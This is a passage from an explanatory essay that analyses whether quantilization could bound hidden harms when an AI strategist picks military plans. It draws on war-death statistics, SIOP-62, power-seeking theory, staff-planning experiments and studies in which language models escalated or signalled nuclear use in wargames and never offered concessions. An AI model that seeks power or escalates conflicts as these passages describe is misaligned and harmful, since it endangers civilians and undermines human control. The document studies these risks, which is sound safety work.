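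These are running totals, so much of the increase since April comes from later spending, not a mistaken forecast. The administration had expected a war of four to six weeks, Kosiak reports, and this was about right for the main fighting. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, an estimate by a Washington research institute, counts 39 days of active combat. Spending continued after the April ceasefire because the navy blockaded Iran with about 20 warships and American forces still launched occasional strikes. By late October the official total was almost twice the April figure.

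Some of the increase did come from costs that officials had missed. In May the Pentagon's acting comptroller attributed a lot of the latest $4 billion rise to better estimates for repairing and replacing equipment. The official total also left out damage to American bases in the region, and it still did in October. CSIS estimated that damage at $4 billion to $9.4 billion and the whole military cost at around $40 billion, compared with $29 billion in the latest official figure it had. In the spring, American officials had told CBS News that the official number was about half the real one (*Iran war's true cost closer to $50 billion, not $25 billion*).

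Other forecasts were too high. Some early estimates put the war's cost at a trillion dollars because, according to CSIS, they assumed longer and more intense fighting. In April the White House was reportedly preparing to ask Congress for $200 billion, but by June the Pentagon was asking for $80 billion, some of it for purposes other than the war.

The Pentagon's bill also leaves out most of the harm. CSIS cites an estimate by Moody's that the war will cost Americans $132 billion, nearly three times the October total. CSIS also lists 13 American deaths, about 40 Israeli deaths, at least 30 deaths in the Gulf states and a reported 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran. A score that counted only American money and lives would have included only 13 of those deaths.

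Quantilization can multiply errors of this kind by up to 1/q. The later count of direct costs exceeded Lindsey's upper figure by $300 billion. If staff plans ran over by that much on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could have an expected overrun of $3 trillion and still meet its guarantee. The true average is surely lower, since Iraq was a very expensive war, but even an average overrun of $30 billion would allow an expected overrun of $300 billion.

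### Extreme plans that staffs wrote

In the earlier thousand-plan example, staffs almost never wrote the ruinous plan. But in military history, some ruinous plans were the staff's main plan, and sometimes the only one ready for use.

In 1914 the general staffs of Europe's continental powers had mobilization plans tied to railway timetables. Germany's plan for a war with Russia began with an attack on France through neutral Belgium. In 1913 its general staff had stopped maintaining a separate plan for sending most of the army east. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August to march against Russia alone, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that nobody could improvise deploying so large an army. Russian generals had resisted a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary because it would disrupt a general one. The invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war.

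Historians disagree about how much these plans spread the war and how much governments chose it. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) points to the pattern of alliances. Either way, the plans were ordinary staff work by the standards of the time, and the war that followed killed about 15 million people.

The American nuclear plan SIOP-62, which took effect in 1961, was more extreme. A joint staff in Omaha wrote it to combine the nuclear forces of all the services in a single attack. Carried out in full, it would have sent more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against roughly 1,000 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and officials estimated that it would kill hundreds of millions of people. It would have struck China even if China had taken no part in the war, and General David Shoup, commandant of the Marine Corps, objected to it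 for that reason. President Eisenhower approved the plan, although it reportedly frightened him.

SIOP-62 also had a flaw in its score. The planners calculated damage to each target from blast and left out fire and radiation. This made every weapon seem less destructive than it was, so they assigned more weapons to reach the damage they wanted.

A quantilizer imitating that staff would have offered little protection, because the ceiling lets it choose a plan every time if the staff writes that plan with probability q or more. In 1961 the Omaha staff, asked for a general-war plan, would almost always have written something like SIOP-62. Neither setting q to 0.1 nor copying the staff exactly would have stopped the AI from choosing such a plan.

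Nobody carried out SIOP-62, so it killed no one. Its supporters would say that it deterred a Soviet attack, which would be a large unscored benefit, and such benefits weaken the guarantee in a different way. Most military plans are also for operations much smaller than general war. An army could remove plans like SIOP-62 from the base distribution before the AI samples from it, but safety would then depend on whoever removed them.

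### An average set by the largest wars

A war can also become ruinous when nobody planned it that way. Records of past wars give some idea of how often this happens, though they count battle deaths and contain little about the plans behind those wars.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analyzed the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in a standard dataset. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16.6 million, which alone adds 175,000 to the average, about 22 times the median. A distribution like this, in which a few extreme values are large enough to dominate the average, is called heavy-tailed.

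Above about 7,000 battle deaths, war sizes fit a power law, with wars becoming about 3.4 times rarer for each tenfold increase in size. Because size grows faster than rarity, each tenfold step adds more to the average war size than the one before. The average would be infinite if the curve went on forever, but it can't, so the average depends on where the curve stops. The next table extends Clauset's curve to several possible stopping points.

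| Largest possible war, in battle deaths | Average war on the curve | Ten times the average |
|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million (the Second World War) | 0.3 million | 3 million |
| 166 million | 0.9 million | 9 million |
| 1 billion | 2.1 million | 21 million |
| 8 billion (roughly everyone alive) | 5.6 million | 56 million |

The median war on this curve has about 26,000 battle deaths in every row. The last column shows the deaths a tenfold ceiling would permit if staff plans led to wars like these and the score ignored the deaths. This number ranges from 3 million to 56 million, depending on an assumption that evidence from past wars cannot settle. A real score would count some of the deaths, and the lower rows extend the curve far beyond its data. But harms that scores do leave out, such as famine and disease, may also grow with the size of the war.

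Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to estimate the average despite this problem. They used 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. Their data also look as if the average were infinite. Because no war can kill more people than exist, they transformed the data to a scale with no upper limit, fitted a heavy-tailed curve, and converted the result back to a scale that ends at the world's population.

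Their average, which they call the shadow mean, is larger than the plain average of the recorded wars because it allows for wars bigger than any so far. With deaths adjusted to today's population, it was about 1.9 to 2.9 times the plain average, depending on the smallest conflict included. With unadjusted deaths, it was 1.6 to 7.5 times the plain average. They still found a very heavy tail after randomly removing up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, and in more than 99 percent of these trials the average still looked infinite. An army that took its k from the historical average could therefore set it several times too low, even before multiplying by 1/q.

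There have been fewer very large wars since 1945, so older wars may be a poor guide to modern ones. To test whether this decline could be chance, Clauset simulated histories that kept the real start dates of wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record. About 62 percent of the simulated histories had a stretch at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The present pattern would have to last roughly another century before it could be distinguished from chance.

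Other statisticians do find a change. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modeled wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, and identified 1950 as the most likely point at which wars became less deadly. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) also found that the pattern had changed, including in the early to mid-19th century. If these papers are right, averages that include the world wars overstate the danger of a typical modern war. But using a shorter period gives an army fewer large wars to learn from, and none of these records contains a nuclear exchange.

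### Escalation, and what the ceiling can still do

How large a war will become is often unclear when it starts. Clauset and colleagues studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars typically became large by escalating, rather than by starting with unusually intense fighting or lasting unusually long. In each additional year, the fighting had roughly a 10 percent risk of becoming twice as deadly and a 1 percent risk of becoming ten or more times as deadly. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but large wars between states did not. The evidence on wars between states is thinner, with only 22 in the yearly data, and the study relied partly on the pattern in civil wars.

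Because wars can escalate, the risk of ruin may be spread across many plans instead of confined to one in a thousand. If all thousand plans carried the same small risk of setting off an enormous war, choosing among them by score would not change that risk, and the expected hidden cost would be the same for the staff, a maximizer, and a quantilizer at any q. The tenfold multiplier applies in full only if the plans that escalate are concentrated near the top of the ranking. Plans surely differ in how likely they are to provoke the other side, so the actual multiplier is somewhere between one and ten, but the battle-death records don't show where.

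The multiplier of 1/q also caps the chance of a disaster, even if the average harm is infinite. An army that relies on this cap needs to know only how often the staff's plans lead to a disaster, not how bad the disaster would be.

By Clauset's figures, a new war between states began every 1.91 years on average, and the model implies one as large as the Second World War every 161 years, so roughly one war in 84 reaches that size. If a staff's plans carried the same risk, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 could raise it to 12 percent, and with q at 0.01 the guarantee would not limit the risk. To be sure of staying below 2 percent, the army would have to keep about the top 60 percent of its staff's plans. If scores ran evenly from 0 to 100, those plans would average 70, compared with 50 for all the staff's plans and 95 for the top tenth.

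A staff planning a limited border operation could reasonably assume a risk well below one in 84, which would allow a smaller q. But it is hard to say how far below, because the wars that grew very large did not usually look exceptional when they began.

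## Which human plans could serve as the base distribution?

*Embedded Agency* leaves open where to find a trustworthy base distribution. For an AI strategist, an army would have to choose specific documents or officers as the source of human plans.

### Starting from every possible plan

The easiest base distribution to build would give every possible plan the same weight. A program could generate the plans by combining units, routes and dates, without any archives or officers. But an army that used this base would lose most of quantilization's protection against unforeseen costs.

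Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use the maze game Pac-Man to explain the problem. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him at once. If he turns right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and in four of them a piece of fruit has the highest score. A player who maximizes the score will therefore usually stay alive, because two of the three outcomes require survival. Turner and Tadepalli call this power-seeking, by which they mean keeping a wide range of options open.

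They prove that the tendency doesn't depend on maximizing. A quantilizer with a uniform base has it at any q, and so does an agent that draws several options at random and takes the best. If one set of outcomes is nine times as large as another and has the right symmetry, at least nine times as many orderings of the scores favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

Suppose the campaign in the border province can end in ten ways. In one, the army hands the province to a civilian government and withdraws, and in the other nine it keeps control of something, such as the port, the railway or the police. With a uniform base distribution and q at 0.1, the quantilizer picks the highest-scoring ending. The army stays in nine-tenths of the possible rankings of the endings by score.

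Weighting by human likelihood can reverse this. If staffs plan for the handover 99.1 percent of the time and for each of the nine other endings 0.1 percent of the time, then at q = 0.1 those nine together have at most a 9 percent chance, and the handover has at least a 91 percent chance, even under a score that ranks it last. At q = 0.01, the nine could together have a 90 percent chance. If staffs usually plan to stay, the weighting offers no protection.

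Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), conjectures that the result extends to uneven bases in which every option in the larger set is at least as likely as any option in the smaller one. The staffs in the example don't meet that condition, because they plan for each way of staying far less often than for the handover. The results also rest on counting score orders, and an army doesn't choose its score at random. A score that subtracts points for every day of fighting might well favor going home.

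A uniform base also makes a quantilizer perform about as well as a maximizer restricted to short strategies. If q is one thousandth and a fixed program prints random plans one after another, the first few thousand will very likely include one from the top thousandth. A maximizer can identify that plan by its position in the list, which takes about twelve binary digits, so a maximizer limited to outputs of about that length can match the quantilizer.

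If the plans are computer programs made of random binary digits, any particular ten-digit program takes up about a thousandth of the space, so the top thousandth must be about as good as the best ten-digit program. This is a worry because a short program can do great damage, for example by building a better planner and carrying out its plans.

If the base distribution consists of human plans, only the first half of the argument holds. A dozen digits can still pick out the best of a few thousand staff plans, so the planner selects just as hard. But a strategy no longer has a large weight merely because it is short. If staffs would hand control of the war to an unrestricted planner one time in a million, a quantilizer with q at one thousandth does so at most one time in a thousand, however few digits the order takes.

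### Four places to find human plans

An army could get human plans from its archives, its staff colleges, the headquarters planning the operation, or expert wargame players. The table gives a rough judgment of each source.

| Source | Number of plans | Secrecy | Fit to the present war | What planners want | Influence of unscored concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archives of real war plans | Few for any one situation | High, except for old plans | Poor | Approval, and a plan that troops can carry out | Real, but by the standards of the time |
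| Staff-college and exercise plans | Possibly hundreds for one scenario | Usually low | Good only if the scenario matches | A good assessment | Partial, since no one can get hurt |
| Options from a live staff | About three to five | High | Best | Success in a war they will answer for | Strong, if there is time |
| Choices of expert wargame players | Possibly thousands | Low for public games | Depends on the game | Winning | Only what the rules reward |

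Archived plans are the most authentic because their writers expected that troops might have to carry them out. But an AI strategist can't choose one for a new war when the ships, bases and enemies in the plan no longer exist. At best, archives can show how staffs tend to plan. They also preserve approved plans better than rejected drafts, and SIOP-62 showed that official approval is weak evidence of safety.

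Staff colleges could supply many more plans. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes a November 2025 exercise in which two groups of 16 officers spent three days developing courses of action for an imaginary task force. The task force had to break through an enemy's defenses in the Indo-Pacific and reopen access by sea. Senior observers judged the final plans comparable to those of an experienced headquarters. But the groups had already used AI to wargame their plans, and several members co-wrote the article, so the observers' judgment is limited evidence about what students produce unaided.

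The same exercise suggests a weakness in ordinary college plans. The two groups using AI completed nine wargame turns in under three hours, while groups without it completed one or two. A plan that students have tested against only one or two enemy responses may contain harms that would show up later in the fighting. During one turn, the software detected a fuel shortage at a staging base, which the students responsible for supply had missed.

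A college could improve the fit by giving its students the real situation. If 60 groups of 16 students wrote three courses of action per group, the army would have 180 plans within days. But 960 officers would know about the operation, and some of the students in the 2025 exercise came from other countries.

A live staff avoids that problem, since its members already have access to the operation. They can also ask a lawyer about a target or an ally about the politics of the province, and they will have to live with the result. This makes their plans the best source for each operation, but they write very few. Their plans may not be purely human either, now that some headquarters use AI planning tools.

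Expert wargame players can make thousands of choices, but they became experts by learning what the rules reward, so their choices are already optimized for the game before the AI begins. If a game counts destroyed power stations as an advantage and leaves out the water contamination that results, good players will destroy power stations. Suppose one planning staff in a thousand would write such a plan, compared with one expert player in five. With q at 0.2, a quantilizer based on the players could choose it every time.

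Military wargames are more serious than commercial ones, but they also leave out much of what makes real commanders careful. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, as saying in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate". Niewood hopes AI imitations of commanders will help. For now, players may commit forces that a real commander would hold back when unsure where the enemy was.

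### What doctrine's tests remove

Live staffs and college students both discard some of their ideas before anyone compares them. The American manual for joint planning, Joint Publication 5-0, uses nearly the same tests as the Marine Corps:

- An adequate course of action can accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance. The Marine Corps word for this is "suitable".
- A feasible one needs no more time, space and resources than the force has.
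- An acceptable one is worth its cost and risk, respects the law of war and can win political support.
- A distinguishable one differs substantially from the other options.
- A complete one sets out who will do what, where, when, why and how.

Acceptability is the only test likely to catch much hidden harm. A plan to destroy a country's power stations can still be adequate, feasible, distinguishable and complete. A score that predicts whether a plan will work already covers much of adequacy and feasibility.

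Screening, like a commander's veto, makes every surviving plan more likely. Suppose it discards half of the plans in the thousand-plan example. The average hidden cost of the remaining plans falls from 6 to 1 if the ruinous plan is discarded, but rises to 11 if it survives. So a staff that rejects half its drafts must reject ruinous plans more than half the time for screening to make the base safer, and if it rejects them less often than that, screening makes the base more dangerous.

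The reduction in variety is also a drawback. Officers who must argue that a plan is acceptable may drop unusual ideas because they are hard to defend, even when they are harmless and would score well. The quantilizer then can't choose those ideas. An army that screens out half its drafts also has to write twice as many to end up with the same number of plans.

The test of distinguishability can also inflate the weight of rarely recommended plans. Suppose a staff would recommend a broad advance 80 percent of the time, an attack along the railway 19 percent, and the power-station plan 1 percent. Its commander expects three clearly different options, so the staff always writes up all three. If the army counted each written option equally, the power-station plan would get a weight of one third. With q also at one third, the quantilizer would then choose it every time. If the army counted only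 recommendations, the chance of choosing that plan would be at most 3 percent.

Staffs may well include an extreme option that they expect the commander to reject, partly to make their favorite look moderate. This carries little risk when a person chooses, but an AI strategist that ranked the options by score might choose the extreme one. It is therefore safer to base the distribution only on the courses of action that staffs recommended, rather than on all the ones they wrote, even though each staff then contributes one plan instead of three.

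### Plans written in a hurry

Some of the best measurements of human planners come from the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. The experiments cover small tactical problems, not campaigns. The Air Force designed them to test AI tools, but they also show the kind of plans people write under time pressure.

In the first experiment, a staff of American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the staff produced three times as many valid solutions with AI, and that the machines made about as many errors as people did. Since the AI run came second, practice may explain some of the improvement.

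The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, had the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon for each target. The human staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked, for subtle reasons such as relying on the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) nevertheless put the software's accuracy on par with people's. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

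The human planners struggled most in the third experiment, in September 2025. Six companies and one military team supplied the AI tools, and personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems ranged from familiar ones, such as planning an airstrike, to unfamiliar ones, such as protecting a disabled ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that evaluators considered 48 percent of these viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool took less than a minute and reached 97 percent.

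Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave many caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them one hour for problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They were given about 20 pages of briefing material, which they often forgot or misremembered. They also worked with unfamiliar substitute data because the real data are classified.

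The AI tools had the same briefing and substitute data, but the company behind the best one had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. The 97 percent figure is for that tool alone. Human operators also had to add weather effects to the simulation by hand. None of the tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan it can execute.

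So the 48 percent is a poor estimate of a trained staff's usual performance. It is more relevant to a crisis, when officers face a problem they haven't practiced and a commander may be most tempted to rely on an AI strategist. A hurried staff is a poor base for a quantilizer because 52 percent of its options fail. If the score detects the failures, the planner can discard them and needs only about twice as many drafts. If the score misses them, the ceiling gives no protection at any q below 0.52, because the planner could choose a failing plan every time.

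The published results measure speed, quantity and validity, but not harm to civilians or the risk of escalation. Still, officers who can't remember the range of a jammer are unlikely to think much about a city's water supply. Time pressure probably makes staff neglect concerns that nobody will check, and a quantilizer depends on their plans to reflect those concerns.

Newer experiments haven't settled this. After a follow-on event in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results again showed much faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the series has since moved towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer and require trade-offs. These problems would be better tests of a base distribution if the Air Force also recorded which harms participants tried to avoid.

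*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports a trial at the US Army Command and General Staff College on mission analysis, an earlier stage of planning. The trial compared a staff of 14 students using standard methods with two students who built a set of AI agents. The staff took about five hours (about 70 person-hours), and the pair took two hours (four person-hours).

The article rated the pair's briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent excluding the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. The AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. The AI couldn't draw the maps, and the section on the enemy and terrain rated only 30 percent. These ratings measure how closely the briefing resembled a single human briefing, not its general quality.

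For quantilization, the omissions matter more than the rating. The AI briefing lacked some risk assessments because the pair hadn't asked the agents for them. Two people supervising software have fewer chances than a room of 14 to notice a risk that isn't already listed. The agents also proposed criteria for comparing courses of action, so the same software could influence both the plans and the score that ranks them. Staffs that save time this way may therefore produce a worse base distribution, even if their briefings look just as good.

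### Copies of the same plan

Even good human plans can mislead a quantilizer if the army counts them wrongly. American planners repeatedly revised War Plan Orange, their plan for a war with Japan, over about three decades. An archive that kept every version would make it seem that many staffs had independently arrived at the same idea.

Suppose an archive contains 1,000 files, and the 40 highest-scoring ones are all versions of a power-station plan that one staff kept revising. With q at 0.1, the planner picks at random from the top 100 files, so it has a 40 percent chance of picking one of those versions. If the archive held only the latest version, the chance would be about 1 percent.

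Deleting every plan that looks similar to another creates the opposite error, giving unusual plans too much weight. Suppose 1,000 staffs plan separately for the same operation, and 960 choose one of ten standard plans while the other 40 each write a different, unusual one. If the army keeps one copy of each distinct plan, it has 50, and the unusual ones make up 80 percent of the base instead of 4 percent. This discards the information that most staffs avoid the unusual plans, and it moves the base back towards the uniform one that Turner and Tadepalli studied.

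The army should therefore count each staff once, however many files it produced. If 300 staffs independently write a broad advance, that plan should get 300 times the weight it would get if one staff had revised it 300 times. Small differences between the independent versions don't matter, because their weights still add up to the same total.

It may be hard to tell whether plans are independent. Staffs borrow from earlier orders and use the same templates, and in future many may start from a draft by the same AI system. An archive of 1,000 plans that all derive from 25 originals contains closer to 25 independent human judgments than 1,000. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer would choose from the top ten plans, which could all derive from a single original.

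### How many plans are enough?

If q is 0.01, an army that collects 1,000 plans has ten left to choose from, and an army that collects the minimum of 100 has only one. Neither 100 nor 1,000 plans is enough to show that the base is safe.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 independent plans and find none of them ruinous. If the AI picks from those same plans, it can't choose one the reviewers would have called ruinous. But the next operation will need new plans. If 0.3 percent of staff plans were ruinous, a sample of 1,000 would still have a 5 percent chance of containing none. The true rate could therefore plausibly be that high, and a quantilizer can multiply it by up to 1/q.

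| q | Plans left from 1,000 | Plausible upper limit on the chance of a ruinous pick next time | Clean plans needed to bring that limit down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 30% | 30,000 |

These numbers hold only if reviewers recognize every ruinous plan, which is optimistic, and if the next operation resembles the ones they studied. The plans must also be independent. If the 1,000 plans amount to only 25 independent ones, the staff's own rate of ruinous plans could be as high as 11 percent, and setting q = 0.1 would no longer guarantee any limit.

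The human staff in the second DASH experiment wrote three options in 16 minutes. At that rate, it would need about 89 hours to write 1,000 options for one small problem. Campaign plans take far longer. If a staff of 16 needs three days to recommend one course of action, as the college groups' schedule suggests, 1,000 recommendations would take 48,000 officer-days, and the minimum of 100 would take 4,800.

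Human staffs alone could write enough plans for a larger q. Three staffs could plan the same operation separately and each recommend one course, and the army could take whichever scores highest. This procedure is a small-batch quantilizer with q at one third. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the chosen plan averages 75, compared with 50 for a single staff. The planning would take 144 officer-days, a modest amount of work for a major campaign.

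Five staffs would raise the average only to 83, while the cost multiplier would rise from 3 to 5. With each extra staff, more officers would also know about the operation, and commanders would have to find more people with the right skills. In a crisis, there may not be three days to spare.

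## Can a language model stand in for the human staff?

Working from the real map, forces and orders, a language model can write a thousand courses of action for the border province in less time than a staff needs to write a few. Running the model inside the headquarters also helps keep the operation secret, because no extra officers have to learn about it.

The quantilizer would then draw plans from an imitation model, which is trained to reproduce human choices, instead of from the staff. Its limit on hidden harm would become a multiple of the hidden harm in the model's plans. This limit protects the army only if the model produces harmful plans about as rarely as officers do.

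### From doctrine to courses of action

The US Army Research Laboratory has built a system that writes plans this way, described in Goecks and Waytowich's *COA-GPT* (2024). The system prompts a commercial language model, GPT-4-Turbo in the tests, to act as a commander's assistant. Its standing instructions include about five sentences of doctrine, which list four offensive tasks, three defensive tasks, and forms of maneuver such as envelopment and frontal attack. The user adds the objective, the terrain and the position of every unit.

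The model returns a named plan with one order for each friendly unit and a short overview. The overview must explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, the same tests that human staffs apply. The model writes this justification itself, so the tests don't rule out any plans unless a person checks whether the plan meets them. An officer can then ask for changes in ordinary language.

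Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The score rose by 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Each version of the system generated five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times.

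With text input and no human feedback, the plans scored higher on average than those of earlier AI systems. The best version's average score was 3.4 percent below a human expert's. The system also lost more of its own units than the expert did, possibly because it gave all its orders at the start, while the expert could adjust throughout the battle.

These results show that a model can write plans that work in one game against a simple opponent, but not that officers would have written the same plans or written them equally often. Feedback from a person raised the scores and made them vary less, which is good in an assistant but may be a flaw in a model meant to imitate human staffs, which differ from one another.

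In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to a large exercise in California, aiming to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. The U.S. Army's announcement, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), included no test results.

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025) compares models with military officers. The researchers removed the names, dates and places from ten historical battles, gave them to models and to officers of several ranks, and compared both sets of analyses with what had happened. The models could not identify any of the battles, so they were probably not repeating a remembered plan. A test of an imitation model would need the same precaution against recall. The paper concludes that models can support officers but that it is too early for AI to command alone. However,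 it measures how sound the analyses are, so a model could do well by reasoning better than the officers rather than by imitating them.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

The most useful test for a base distribution is to give many people and a model the same decision and compare how often they choose each action. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues did this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which Chinese militia boats faced a US carrier group. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams had 21 possible actions across the two moves.

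The researchers asked three OpenAI models to simulate such teams, including their discussions, and ran 80 games for each setup.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by experts | Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first one |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

Of the models compared, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most individual actions, but it was much more likely than they were to turn aggressive after a calm start. A model can choose each action as often as human staffs do and still combine the actions in ways they would not. Suppose half of all staffs blockade a port, the other half cut the power, and none does both. A model that chose each action half the time, independently of the other, would do both in a quarter of its plans.

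"About as often" in the table means only that Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. If none of the 48 teams chose some action, experts in general might still choose it up to 6 percent of the time. The study therefore can't show whether a model chooses a one-in-a-thousand plan as rarely as experts do.

The models also lacked the variety of real teams, and their simulated players rarely disagreed. Describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change what they did. With these models, at least, an army could not get a realistic mix of cautious and bold staffs by describing the players that way.

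*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on four crisis exercises. The models received the same briefings and options that groups of MBA students had received. They picked the students' action 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time.

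This disagreement may not count against the model, because each decision had only one human answer to compare with. Two groups of students might have disagreed with each other just as often. Finding out would require giving many human groups the same decision, which is the expensive work that the model was supposed to replace.

Other evidence also suggests that models vary too little. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, with more than 200 human volunteers. The models' strategies were simpler and more stereotyped than the humans', and humans took all ten top places in the first tournament that included both. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that some studies find that models reproduce human distributions overall, while others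 find that more capable models become more deterministic. If the latter studies are right, a model that plans better could be worse at imitating human staff. This matters because a quantilizer would have little to select from if it drew a thousand variations on three standard plans.

### How readily models escalate

Most of the models in a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues escalated conflicts between invented countries, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London later tested more capable models in longer crises. In his *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options running from surrender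 to all-out nuclear war.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of the games. Tactical nuclear use was less common, and full-scale nuclear war was rare. After one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. *Shall we play a game*, also from King's College London, reports that the models never used any of the eight options that gave ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

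Payne's games had no human players, so they don't measure how far the models' behavior was from that of humans. But human leaders sometimes make concessions, as the Soviet Union did when it removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962. If an imitation model never writes a plan that makes concessions, a quantilizer that samples from it can't choose one at any q.

The models' behavior also depended heavily on time limits. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 percent of those with one, while Claude won every game without a deadline and only a third of those with one. An army that tested a model only without deadlines could therefore badly misjudge how the model would plan in a crisis.

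League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a calmer result at first. Their AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side more nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told the side with more weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't separate the possible causes. If explicit objectives make models escalate, that is a problem for military planning, because an AI strategist always has one. League and Dawson also cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, but the university gives that number for mutual signaling.

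Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, asking every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. The study has no human answers for comparison, but whatever the human rate is, at least one of these two models must differ from it by a factor of 1.7 or more.

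For 24 percent of the crisis questions, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A quantilizer needs some variety, though a commander who wants dependable advice would see these split answers as a defect. Nobody has measured how often human staffs would split in the same way.

Small changes to the question also changed the answers. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real doctrine. Adding sentences about threats to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised one model's rate by 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Whoever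 writes the prompt can therefore change the base distribution without changing q.

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* announced these results in December 2026, but the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were already behind the best then available. Newer models may resemble human staffs more or less closely than these did.

### What an imitation error does to the ceiling

The effect of such errors on the guarantee is easy to calculate. Let M(x) be the chance that the model writes plan x, and let r be the number of times likelier that is than the staff's chance, so that M(x) = r × B(x). A quantilizer that draws from the model obeys

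Q(x) ≤ M(x)/q = (r/q) × B(x).

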